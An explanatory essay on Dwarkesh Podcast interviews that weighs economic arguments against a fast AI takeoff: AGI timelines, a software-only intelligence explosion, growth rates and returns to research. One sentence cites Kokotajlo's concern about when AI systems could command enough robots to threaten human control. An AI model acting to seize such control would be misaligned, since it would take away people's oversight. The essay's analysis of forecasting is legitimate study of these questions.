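# The economic case against a fast AI takeoff on the Dwarkesh Podcast

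## The episodes and the three claims in dispute

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers, economists and historians at length. Several guests have predicted a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far stronger within months or a few years.

In the first months of 2025, Patel published two episodes whose guests argued against that picture on economic grounds. The first, released on 9 January, runs for 59 minutes. Patel recorded it before an audience in Berkeley at the Progress Conference 2024, which the Roots of Progress Institute held for people who want to understand and speed up scientific and economic progress. His guest was Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with Alex Tabarrok and runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme. Cowen supports growth and helped start the movement he was addressing. He and Patrick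 Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote the article that proposed "progress studies" as a field. The episode covers AI and growth for about the first 15 minutes and again for a few minutes near the end. Much of the rest is about other subjects, such as the Beatles and Stalin's library. Cowen makes his case in a series of short answers and doesn't build a model of it.

The other episode, of 17 April 2025, lasts three hours and eight minutes and is almost entirely about AI. Its guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that Besiroglu co-founded. They had just left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel disclosed that he holds a stake in it. Erdil and Besiroglu met on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus, when Besiroglu was a graduate student doing economics research at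 Cambridge and Erdil was a computer science undergraduate in Ankara. Both men think automation would be enormously valuable and want to hasten it, though they doubt it will come soon.

Two other episodes of the podcast serve as a contrast. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (4 June 2024) is a four-and-a-half-hour interview with a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, who was then setting up an investment firm and had just released an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* (3 April 2025) appeared two weeks before the conversation with Erdil and Besiroglu. Its guests were Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and now directs the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander, whose blogs are *Slate Star Codex* and *Astral Codex Ten*. They had just published a scenario, also called *AI 2027*, that follows AI progress month by month.

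### Three claims that often travel together

The forecast that Aschenbrenner describes to Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* links the claims. By 2027 or 2028, he expects something close to a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that could replace a remote employee without the firm reorganising its work. In his forecast, AI research is one of the first jobs it takes over. Fleets of tens of millions of chips then run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers, who do perhaps a decade of research in a year. The resulting systems solve robotics, and the robots set off an "industrial explosion" that compresses a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

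Someone who hears that as one story will tend to accept or reject it whole. It contains three separate claims:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years.
- AI research will then accelerate itself through software alone.
- The whole economy will grow explosively.

AGI has no agreed threshold. In the April 2025 episode, the term means, in practice, an AI that can do everything a remote worker does. When Patel asked for a date, Besiroglu asked whether he meant literally everything or most things. Erdil said he meant literally everything, which is about the most demanding definition available and one reason his date is so late.

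In the claim about software, AI systems find better algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Those algorithms make AI systems more capable and cheaper to run, so more and better systems work on the next round of algorithms. People usually call this loop a software-only intelligence explosion, and the speakers also call it a "software-only singularity". The dispute is about the fixed stock of chips, since hardly anyone doubts that AI progress would speed up if algorithms, chips and data all grew quickly at once.

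The claim about the economy concerns total output, which includes food, housing, medicine and transport as well as data centres. An AI laboratory could double its pace of discovery every few months and barely change the growth rate of the whole economy if hospitals and building sites kept working as before.

| | AGI within a few years | AI research accelerates itself through software alone | The whole economy grows explosively |
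|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | Open: gives no date | Open: answers only with diminishing returns | Rejects |
| Ege Erdil | Rejects: around 2045 | Doubts | Accepts, once AI can replace workers broadly |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Rejects: a few years before Erdil's date | Doubts, unless AGI comes very early | Accepts, once AI can replace workers broadly |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Accepts: 2027–28 | Accepts: about a tenfold speed-up | Accepts, as an "industrial explosion" |
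| Daniel Kokotajlo | Accepts: 2027, later 2029 | Accepts | Open |
| Scott Alexander | Accepts: 2027 | Accepts | Open |

Cowen told Patel that he trusts the AI experts on AI itself and that most economists are "asleep" to its promise, which may surprise readers who have seen him classed as an AI sceptic. He said he would not be shocked if, within three years, a model regularly beat human experts on hard economics questions. None of these remarks gives a date for AGI. He said even less about self-accelerating research. When Patel suggested that AIs can make more AIs, Cowen replied that the classical economists David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus had already understood the point, only with humans: people bred quickly, other factors of production stayed scarce, and each extra person added less. His answer is about the economy and doesn't settle whether a laboratory full of AI researchers could improve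 its own algorithms at an accelerating rate, so the cell for that claim stays open. Cowen firmly opposes only the claim in the last column.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth, but they deny that it is near or that software alone will produce it. Besiroglu compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks it would be silly to call a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power did rise steeply, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth came from all of these changes together. He expects very capable AI to be one contributor among many in the same way.

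"Doubts" fits the middle column better than "rejects" because Besiroglu called the logic of the argument fine and the evidence ambiguous in the conversation. Patel's wording in his introduction was stronger: he wrote that the two do not find an intelligence explosion plausible. When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI did arrive in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high". He reasoned that the world will not have accumulated very much computing power by then, so such an early AGI would have to owe a great deal to better software. His doubt about the software loop therefore comes partly from his long timeline, and evidence for early AGI ought to weaken both.

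Kokotajlo and Alexander built their scenario around the speed of research. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, they explained to Patel their main measure, the "R&D progress multiplier", which is how many months of unaided progress researchers make in one month with AI help. In the scenario, the multiplier for algorithms is about five in early 2027, AGI arrives that year, and superintelligence possibly follows in 2028. Alexander said they concentrate on coding because they think it starts the explosion, after which faster research can fix whatever AI still does badly. How fast the whole economy would grow is a separate question. According to Patel, Kokotajlo cares most about when AI systems will command enough robots to threaten human control, which could happen at many different rates of GDP growth. Kokotajlo has since changed his date for AGI, arguing in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez,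 recorded on 9 September 2025, that it could come by 2029.

The guests in the two economic episodes agree only about the near term. They all argue against expecting upheaval by 2027, and they talk a great deal about bottlenecks, the inputs or tasks that limit total output however much the others grow. A government that believed Cowen would prepare for decades of steady, compounding change, while one that believed Erdil and Besiroglu would prepare for a long and fairly ordinary interval followed by the fastest growth in history.

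### How fast is explosive?

Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate turn into very large differences in outcome. If an economy grows by a fraction *g* each year, the time it takes to double is

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent that gives about 35 years, roughly a working life. At 20 percent it gives 3.8 years and at 30 percent 2.6.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
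|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.2 times |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
| 20 percent | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.8 times |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1,024 times |

Explosive growth here means growth of the whole economy at 20 to 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. The speakers' figures vary. Patel asked Cowen about growth of "20% plus", and Cowen, explaining what would not happen, spoke of 40 percent. In April Patel set the bar above 30 percent, and Erdil spoke of 30 percent in place of 3. In the same conversation, Besiroglu made a rough calculation of how soon a chip doing human work would earn back its price, and arrived at an economy that doubles in something like a year, which is growth of about 100 percent. Over a decade, that rate would make the economy about a thousand times as large, compared with 14 times at 30 percent. It is probably best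 to treat 30 percent as the claim and the one-year doubling as an illustration of how much higher a simple calculation can go.

There are few historical comparisons. Cowen thinks the Industrial Revolution may be the most important event in human history, yet he put its typical growth at about 1.5 percent a year, which doubles output in about 47 years. Patel pointed out to him that China grew around 10 percent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, and Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 a head. Erdil thinks China in the 1990s and 2000s gives a fair sense of very fast growth, though he forecasts something even faster. Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which would raise it from 2 percent to 2.5 and shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 28.

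The arithmetic also helps separate objections about how large an economy can get from objections about how quickly it can get there. Erdil told Patel that some economists respond to a forecast of 30 percent growth by asking how much more valuable a haircut or a restaurant meal could ever become. He calls this an objection about levels to a claim about rates. An economy takes about 233 years to grow a hundredfold at 2 percent a year and under 18 at 30 percent, and few economists would argue that the limits on improving haircuts make the slower path impossible. Erdil's reply seems right, but it doesn't answer Cowen's objection, which is mostly about time. Cowen doubts that clinical trials, power plant construction and committee decisions can go much faster, whatever they eventually make possible.

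### Production functions, productivity and substitution

Economists argue about these questions with three ideas, and a bakery will do to illustrate all of them.

A production function is a rule that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves that four bakers and two ovens can produce, and how many more a fifth baker would add. For a whole country, the usual inputs are labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). In the rough version Erdil gave Patel, output has an elasticity of about 0.6 with respect to labour and 0.3 with respect to capital, which means that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent and 1 percent more capital raises it by about 0.3 percent. If those numbers held over large changes, doubling labour alone would raise output by about 52 percent, doubling capital alone by 23 percent,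 and doubling both by 87 percent. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu care so much about AI that can replace workers. China accumulated capital very quickly but its labour force did not multiply, whereas a country with AI workers could multiply both at once.

Total factor productivity rises when output grows by more than the added labour and capital explain. If a bakery starts letting its dough rise overnight, and the same bakers with the same ovens turn out a fifth more loaves, its total factor productivity has gone up by a fifth. Inventions, better management and better policy can all raise it. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contribution of labour and capital from output growth.

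The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Butter and margarine have a high one in a bakery: when butter gets dearer, the baker switches. Flour and ovens have one close to zero, since no quantity of flour makes up for a missing oven. (This is a different number from Erdil's 0.6 and 0.3, which say how much output responds to one input. The shared word "elasticity" causes a lot of confusion.)

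Here is what the number does. Take two equally important inputs, leave one fixed, and multiply the other. In the standard formula, which assumes a constant elasticity, output grows as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | One input grows 10 times | One input grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. At 0.5, output can never more than double, even if the plentiful input becomes infinite. At 1, the gains shrink in proportion but never stop, and above 1 the scarce input stops mattering much. Cowen described the low-elasticity case to Patel. He said that if there are five factors of production and intelligence suddenly becomes abundant, the other four constrain output more and each further unit of intelligence is worth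 less. In the April episode, Erdil asked anyone who argues this way to say how large the elasticity is. Cowen had not given a figure, and Erdil did not offer one for AI either.

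## The argument that AGI is decades away

When Patel asked for the date of a drop-in remote worker, Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu, who is a little more optimistic, told him to shade that by five years or 20 percent, which gives 2040 or 2041. (Patel rounded the wait up to 30 years in his reply, and the episode's first chapter has the title "AGI will take another 3 decades". Neither man claimed that much.)

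Erdil began by arguing that extrapolating trends can't show when AGI will arrive. Extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has already automated, as he said the economist Robin Hanson likes to do, suggests that full automation is centuries away, which Erdil doesn't believe. Extrapolating how impressive AI systems look gives a date of 2027 or 2030, but nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do a whole job. Erdil instead proposed estimating how many core capabilities AI needs before it can transform the economy and how quickly it has been acquiring them.

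### Counting capabilities

Besiroglu did the counting, in four steps:

1. Over roughly ten years, AI developers multiplied the compute behind their largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude. (Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)
2. In that time AI gained about three major capabilities: playing complex games such as Go and Dota, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is one every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude.
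3. AI still lacks several capabilities that remote work requires. He suggested coherence over very long tasks, agency, and a full understanding of images, sound and video as well as text.
4. Only three or four more orders of magnitude look affordable. Beyond that, data centres, energy and chip factories would take a sizeable share of world output.

At the old pace, the three missing capabilities would take nine years and arrive in 2034. The date is later because there isn't enough compute to keep up that pace. Each capability requires three orders of magnitude more compute, so all three would require nine, and the available compute is enough for only one capability.

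Besiroglu's estimate of the compute budget seems reasonable. Later in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, the director of Epoch AI and its head of data, forecast that growth in training compute would slow from about five times a year to nearer three, and that the largest training run of 2030 would use about a thousand times the compute of current ones. That increase of three orders of magnitude would use up most of Besiroglu's budget by the end of the decade.

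The weak step is the number of capabilities still missing. Besiroglu introduced each item on his list with "maybe", and the date depends heavily on how long the list is:

| Capabilities missing in 2025 | Arrival at one every three years | Extra training compute at three orders of magnitude each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 2034 | 1 billion times |
| 5 | 2040 | 1 million billion times |
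| 7 | 2046 | 1 billion trillion times |

If AI keeps gaining capabilities at the same pace as before, it would have to be missing about seven of them for AGI to arrive as late as 2045. If it is missing three, each would have to take more than twice as long as the earlier ones did.

The count of past capabilities is just as flexible. Besiroglu treated five years of game-playing as one capability, and reasoning, coding and mathematics together as another. Someone who counted those last three separately would find five capabilities in ten years, and at that rate the three missing ones would arrive in 2031. Someone else might merge agency with long-horizon coherence, since both involve carrying out a long plan, and find only two missing. There's no agreed rule for dividing up capabilities, and whoever draws up the list also decides when each one has been achieved. The method is a decent way to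 organise an intuition about how much is left, but it isn't precise enough to favour 2031 over 2045.

### Why the list might be longer than it looks

Erdil thinks people undercount because they underestimate ordinary jobs. He said they suppose that a travel agent's job is to book hotels and flights, but booking takes up little of the agent's time, so an AI that booked flights perfectly would automate only a small part of the job. Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that, in the same sense, everything people do in the world is made up of body movements, and the hard part is putting them together.

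A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will complete a ten-step task correctly about 60 percent of the time and a fifty-step task about 8 percent of the time. An agent that corrects its errors would succeed far more often, which is presumably why long-horizon coherence is on Besiroglu's list.

A few weeks after the episode, the two men and their co-founder applied the same idea to programming in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most software engineering jobs. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, already write nearly all machine code, and they never came close to eliminating the profession. As AI wrote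 more of the code, engineers would spend more time defining what an application should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating with other teams. Software engineering might therefore be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI begins to automate and one of the last that it automates fully.

Their own firm, Mechanize, is a small example. It tells recruits in *What working at Mechanize is like* that "humans writing code is too slow" and that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents. Yet in May 2026 it was still advertising for software engineers.

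Whole projects are a better test of this than single tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. That was in April, and developers have released much stronger models since. The same article describes evidence from METR, which measures AI capabilities, that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding in just a few years. The failure rate could therefore fall quickly. Still, a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the view that remote work is a collection of small tasks like booking flights.

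The other support for a long list is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people do without thinking. Erdil's example was multiplying 100-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head but was almost the first problem that computers solved. Besiroglu explained the pattern with evolution. Humans have had advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years and chess for much less, and such skills added little to fitness when they appeared, so evolution has barely optimised people for them. Machines can therefore overtake humans at these skills without being very good in absolute terms. Evolution has had far longer to refine moving, seeing and pursuing goals in a changing environment.

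If that is right, people will tend to misjudge AI. Someone who solves competition programming problems is usually also a good engineer, so employers sensibly hire on that basis. Besiroglu said the two skills are less correlated in AI systems. The OpenAI model that seemed best at competition problems in early 2025 was not the one that helped programmers most.

Patel argued that the paradox could instead imply fast progress. Animals can't do remote work, he said, and humans differ from them in being able to form and carry out long-term plans. If that ability evolved recently, AI should learn it quickly, as it learned chess. Erdil disagreed, saying that animals do pursue long-term goals and already have many of the capabilities of a good worker. He said they lack language and culture, which give each human far better training data than an animal gets from raw experience. He added that an AI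 with the competences of an animal might already amount to AGI.

Neither of them had much evidence about how old long-term planning is, and the discussion came down to whether a lion could learn to hunt lizards in the Sahara. But the paradox is a stronger argument about robots than about remote workers, because controlling a body is the oldest skill and remote work requires very little of it.

### Cheap unhobblings and longer tasks

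Patel also questioned whether adding the missing capabilities would take much compute. He used Aschenbrenner's word "unhobblings" for changes that release abilities a model already has. On this view, current systems are something like infant AGIs that developers hold back by training them only on text, or by giving them only a few minutes of context about a job. Patel's best evidence was that developers had turned a model trained on internet text into a competent chatbot with about 1 percent more compute, and that reasoning seemed to have taken a similarly small share. He asked why teaching a model to use a computer should be any different.

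Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy to add only because the technology it depends on is already in place. A researcher who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of data and much faster ways of running models. He said agency may look just as simple once someone has achieved it, but still take years of supporting work. He and Erdil also pointed to AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself Go and chess from scratch. In its day someone could have called it a small AGI that only needed its limitations removed, but researchers who tried the approach on mathematics and other fields made little progress.

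This is a good answer to the claim that unhobbling always takes few resources. It defends the count less well, because it implies that an advance can require almost no resources once the groundwork exists. The main question was how much of the groundwork for agency existed by 2025. The AlphaZero comparison doesn't settle this, because language models had already carried over to many more fields than AlphaZero did.

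Patel's other evidence was METR's measurements of task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 percent time horizon. Patel said the horizon was doubling every seven months, which would bring tasks of a month or a year within reach by 2030.

The trend has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. On Patel's trend the horizon would have doubled once in those seven months, but it grew to at least four and a half times its earlier length. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody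 knows how much further the best models have got. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. If the 50 percent horizon keeps doubling about every four months from 16 hours, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, some three years ahead of Patel's date.

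In the episode, Erdil objected to the kind of task METR uses. METR has to choose compact, self-contained problems with a clear score so that it can evaluate AIs on them. In one of his examples, the AI must repair a model with a scrambled component until the model recovers most of its performance. He argued that a person who could do that would probably be a good researcher, but that an AI that can do it may lack many other skills that every researcher has.

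Forecasters who have become more bullish often make a similar distinction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a 50 percent time horizon of years to decades on some software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and require little novel thinking. It nearly doubles its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but only to a little under 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

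The objection still stands, but it now applies more narrowly. In the episode, Erdil thought it very possible that the methods behind reasoning would work badly for agency. For well-specified software tasks, long-horizon agency arrived within about a year. The pace surprised people much closer to the work. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that software forecasts from 14 January 2026 already felt "much too conservative" the following month. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

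### Erdil's case from revenue and compute

Nine days after the episode, Erdil published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), which makes an argument that doesn't involve counting capabilities. He gave even odds that remote work would be fully automated within about 20 years, and a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten.

He starts from wages. Labour receives about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He takes that as the revenue that would go with full automation. Then he asks how long Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, would need to reach it:

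- If its revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, seven or eight years.
- If it kept adding the same amount every quarter, as it had since early 2023, centuries.
- If the growth rate fell by about 30 percent with each doubling, about two decades.

Erdil prefers the path with gradually falling growth because industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies doubled their combined revenue every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000, that revenue has doubled at most twice after inflation.

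The slowdown that Erdil saw in Nvidia's accounts has reversed. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, an annual rate of $385 billion and up 106 percent on the year before, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). In the straight-line growth he described, each quarter added about $20 billion to the annual rate, but the last four quarters added about $50 billion each.

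His date barely changes, though. $20 trillion is 5.7 doublings from $385 billion. At last year's pace, Nvidia would get there in about five and a half years, in early 2032. If the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling from now on, Nvidia would need 15 to 18 years, depending on how smoothly the rate falls, which again puts the date in the early 2040s. Almost the whole gap between a ten-year forecast and a twenty-year one comes from the assumed slowdown. Some slowdown is very likely for a company that already earns this much, but one precedent from the dotcom years isn't enough to show how steep it will be.

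Erdil also estimates how much compute AI workers would need. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total in 20 years will be around 10^26, about ten times the compute of every human brain on Earth. He considers that a natural point for AI to overtake human work in economic importance.

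The calculation assumes that an AI worker will at first need at least as much compute as the person it replaces. Erdil defends this with Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many separate actions. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI moves on to tasks that evolution prepared people for. He adds that in early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, close to world output per person.

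The threshold of ten times the compute of all human brains looks high, because remote workers are a small minority of humanity and AI could match their brains long before reaching it. Another difficulty, which Erdil acknowledges, is that firms would use scarce AI workers to replace their most productive staff first. Also, if AI systems came to think much faster or better than any human, comparing them one for one with human brains would be of little use.

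In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Erdil's median was 40 years until 99 percent of fully remote jobs would be automatable. Kokotajlo's was four and Cotra's thirteen. By April 2025 Erdil had halved his figure, for what sounds like a stricter milestone. The essay on software engineering that he and Besiroglu wrote the next month gives no date, and none of the six essays that Mechanize listed on its website in May 2026 has a title that suggests a revision. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that Google completed a deal to hire Mechanize's talent in September 2026, and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, but these moves don't show a change in forecast.

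### How the speakers' own tests stand

Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil what would convince them that the last big capability had arrived. Besiroglu named a game and a revenue figure. Elsewhere in the conversation, Erdil made a short-term prediction about booking flights and complained about mathematics. Later evidence is relevant to all four points.

| Achievement | What the guests said in April 2025 | Status in October 2026 |
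|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight | Erdil: probably by the end of 2025 | Partly met |
| Finishing an unfamiliar new game | Besiroglu: would be a substantial update | Partly met |
| An interesting mathematical concept from a model | Erdil: had never seen one | Partly met |
| $100 billion of revenue at OpenAI | Besiroglu: about 40 percent likely, not a huge update | Unmet |
| $500 billion of revenue at OpenAI | Besiroglu: would update "quite a lot" | Unmet |

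Erdil expected agents to be able to book flights within months, but he thought this would matter little because almost nobody has a job that consists of booking flights. Later in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman still listed agents doing simple computer tasks consistently, cheaply and fast among the things they expected by 2030. That suggests agents could already do such tasks, but not dependably. Experiments that give agents a whole job are more informative. 80,000 Hours describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complex work.

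Besiroglu wanted a model to download and finish a game from the online shop Steam that was released after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't have read any guides. He and Erdil had been discussing Claude, Anthropic's model, which was then playing *Pokémon Red*. Erdil pointed out that Claude had spent 48 hours stuck in a cave called Mount Moon, even though it could explain how to get out.

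The nearest standard test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small abstract games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best AI systems scored at most 0.5 percent. That September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower figure is better for comparing models. Both figures show a very large rise in six months in the skill that Erdil found missing, which is working out an unfamiliar environment and acting on what one has learned. A commercial game is longer and visually richer, though, and a player may have to keep track of a plan for dozens of hours, so someone would have to run Besiroglu's version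 before it counted as met.

Erdil said that reasoning models know more theorems than any person, yet he had never seen one produce a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Even an item fit for a Sunday magazine's maths column would have counted. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported that the manuscripts include work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, both central subjects in mathematics. OpenAI has warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

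If even a few of the new results hold up, they would refute the general point of Erdil's complaint, that models only retrieve and apply what others have found. But Erdil specifically asked for a concept, and Besiroglu had also distinguished solving a neatly stated problem from inventing a way of thinking that helps others later. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians must judge whether it contains an interesting idea, and they have had the manuscripts for only a day.

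Revenue is the easiest test to state, though the latest figures are unofficial. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. Six weeks earlier, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) gave a figure of a little over $40 billion, so the two reports may not be using quite the same measure. At $70 billion, OpenAI would still be short of the $100 billion that Besiroglu said would not change his view much. Patel thought that $100 billion should change it, since AlphaZero was never going to earn that much. Erdil replied that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. His point is fair, since a useful product can earn high revenue without being able to do everything a worker does. Yet Besiroglu did accept $500 billion as evidence. Starting from $70 billion, OpenAI would reach that in 2028 if its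 revenue tripled every year and in 2029 if it doubled.

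## Returns to research and the software-only intelligence explosion

If AGI arrived early, the world would gain an enormous number of minds, and some of them would work on improving AI. Their effect would depend on how much faster technology improves when more minds work on it, a question economists have long studied with human researchers.

### Do more researchers mean faster growth?

When a bakery buys an oven, only that bakery can use it. When a baker finds that dough rises better overnight, every bakery can copy the method, and it never wears out. A larger population should find more such ideas, and everyone can benefit from each of them. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this in 1990, and Chad Jones revised it in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use Jones's equation, which contains Romer's as a special case. Leaving out a constant, it is

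growth rate of *A* = (research effort)^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, and λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. In most fields, λ is probably below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Romer's version sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate permanently. In Jones's version β is positive, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress, and technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year for long enough, technology ends up growing by *r* percent a year.

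Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated *r* for the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their data, total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. They put *r* at about 0.32, which means that sustaining productivity growth requires research effort to grow roughly three times as fast as productivity.

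On these numbers, a rough calculation suggests that adding researchers raises productivity, but far less than in proportion. Suppose λ is 1 and the US doubles its researchers overnight. Productivity growth doubles at first, then the extra growth fades as the easier discoveries run out. Productivity ends up about 25 percent higher than it would have been, with a little over half of that gain in the first 13 or 14 years. A thousand times as many researchers would eventually make productivity about nine times as high.

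These estimates are less certain than they look. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to Bloom's data, they got a similar *r*, about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data were only about as informative as three. The data couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. Almost nobody believes that, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside this dataset.

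Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, described a rival explanation for the falling returns on Epoch AI's podcast. James Bessen and a co-author argue that ideas have not become harder to find, and that firms increasingly spend on research to take business from one another. Trammell gave the example of Amazon, whose founder became a multibillionaire by perfecting its logistics. Without Amazon, people would shop at Walmart and might be only slightly worse off. Trammell wasn't sure that Bessen is entirely right. If Bessen is right, Bloom's figure partly measures wasteful competition, and research that avoided it could achieve more.

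Trammell's main complaint about Jones's equation is that it doesn't limit how much research people can do in parallel. More engineers can improve an assembly line faster, but even an infinite number could improve it only so much in five minutes. He added that AI might loosen this limit, since much of it comes from how slowly human brains communicate. A single larger artificial mind could hold a whole project that a team of people would have to divide up. The equation could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much AI would speed up research.

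### Cowen's case against Jones

Patel told Cowen that a tenfold rise in population produces explosive growth in Jones's model, and asked why he didn't accept it. Cowen replied that the model relies far too much on one factor. He said the world's effective population, measured by purchasing power, has grown a great deal, yet most fields became less innovative until about four years ago. He thinks innovation depends on the quality of the best people and institutions. His example was Renaissance Florence, which had only about 60,000 people but produced extraordinary art because so many things went right at the top.

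His point about innovation is weaker than it sounds, because Jones's equation allows for it. When β is well above zero, research effort can rise year after year while the growth rate stays constant. Florence is better evidence. Many towns have had 60,000 people without producing anything similar, so headcount doesn't explain which places innovate. But Jones's model is about the total for a connected world over decades, where the luck of particular cities matters less. Over much longer periods, population seems to matter. Trammell cited a 1993 paper in which Michael Kremer estimated that, for most of the last million years, each doubling of the population doubled the rate at which people improved their productivity. Trammell acknowledged that the data are very rough.

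Cowen wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change its rate of economic growth. Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth of today's population could have today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, because shrinking can destroy a society, as it can a company, while growing doesn't bring proportionate benefits. This asymmetry, which he called "oddly asymmetric", may hold for a sudden change. But if today's technology needs something like today's population, population growth must have helped make that technology possible.

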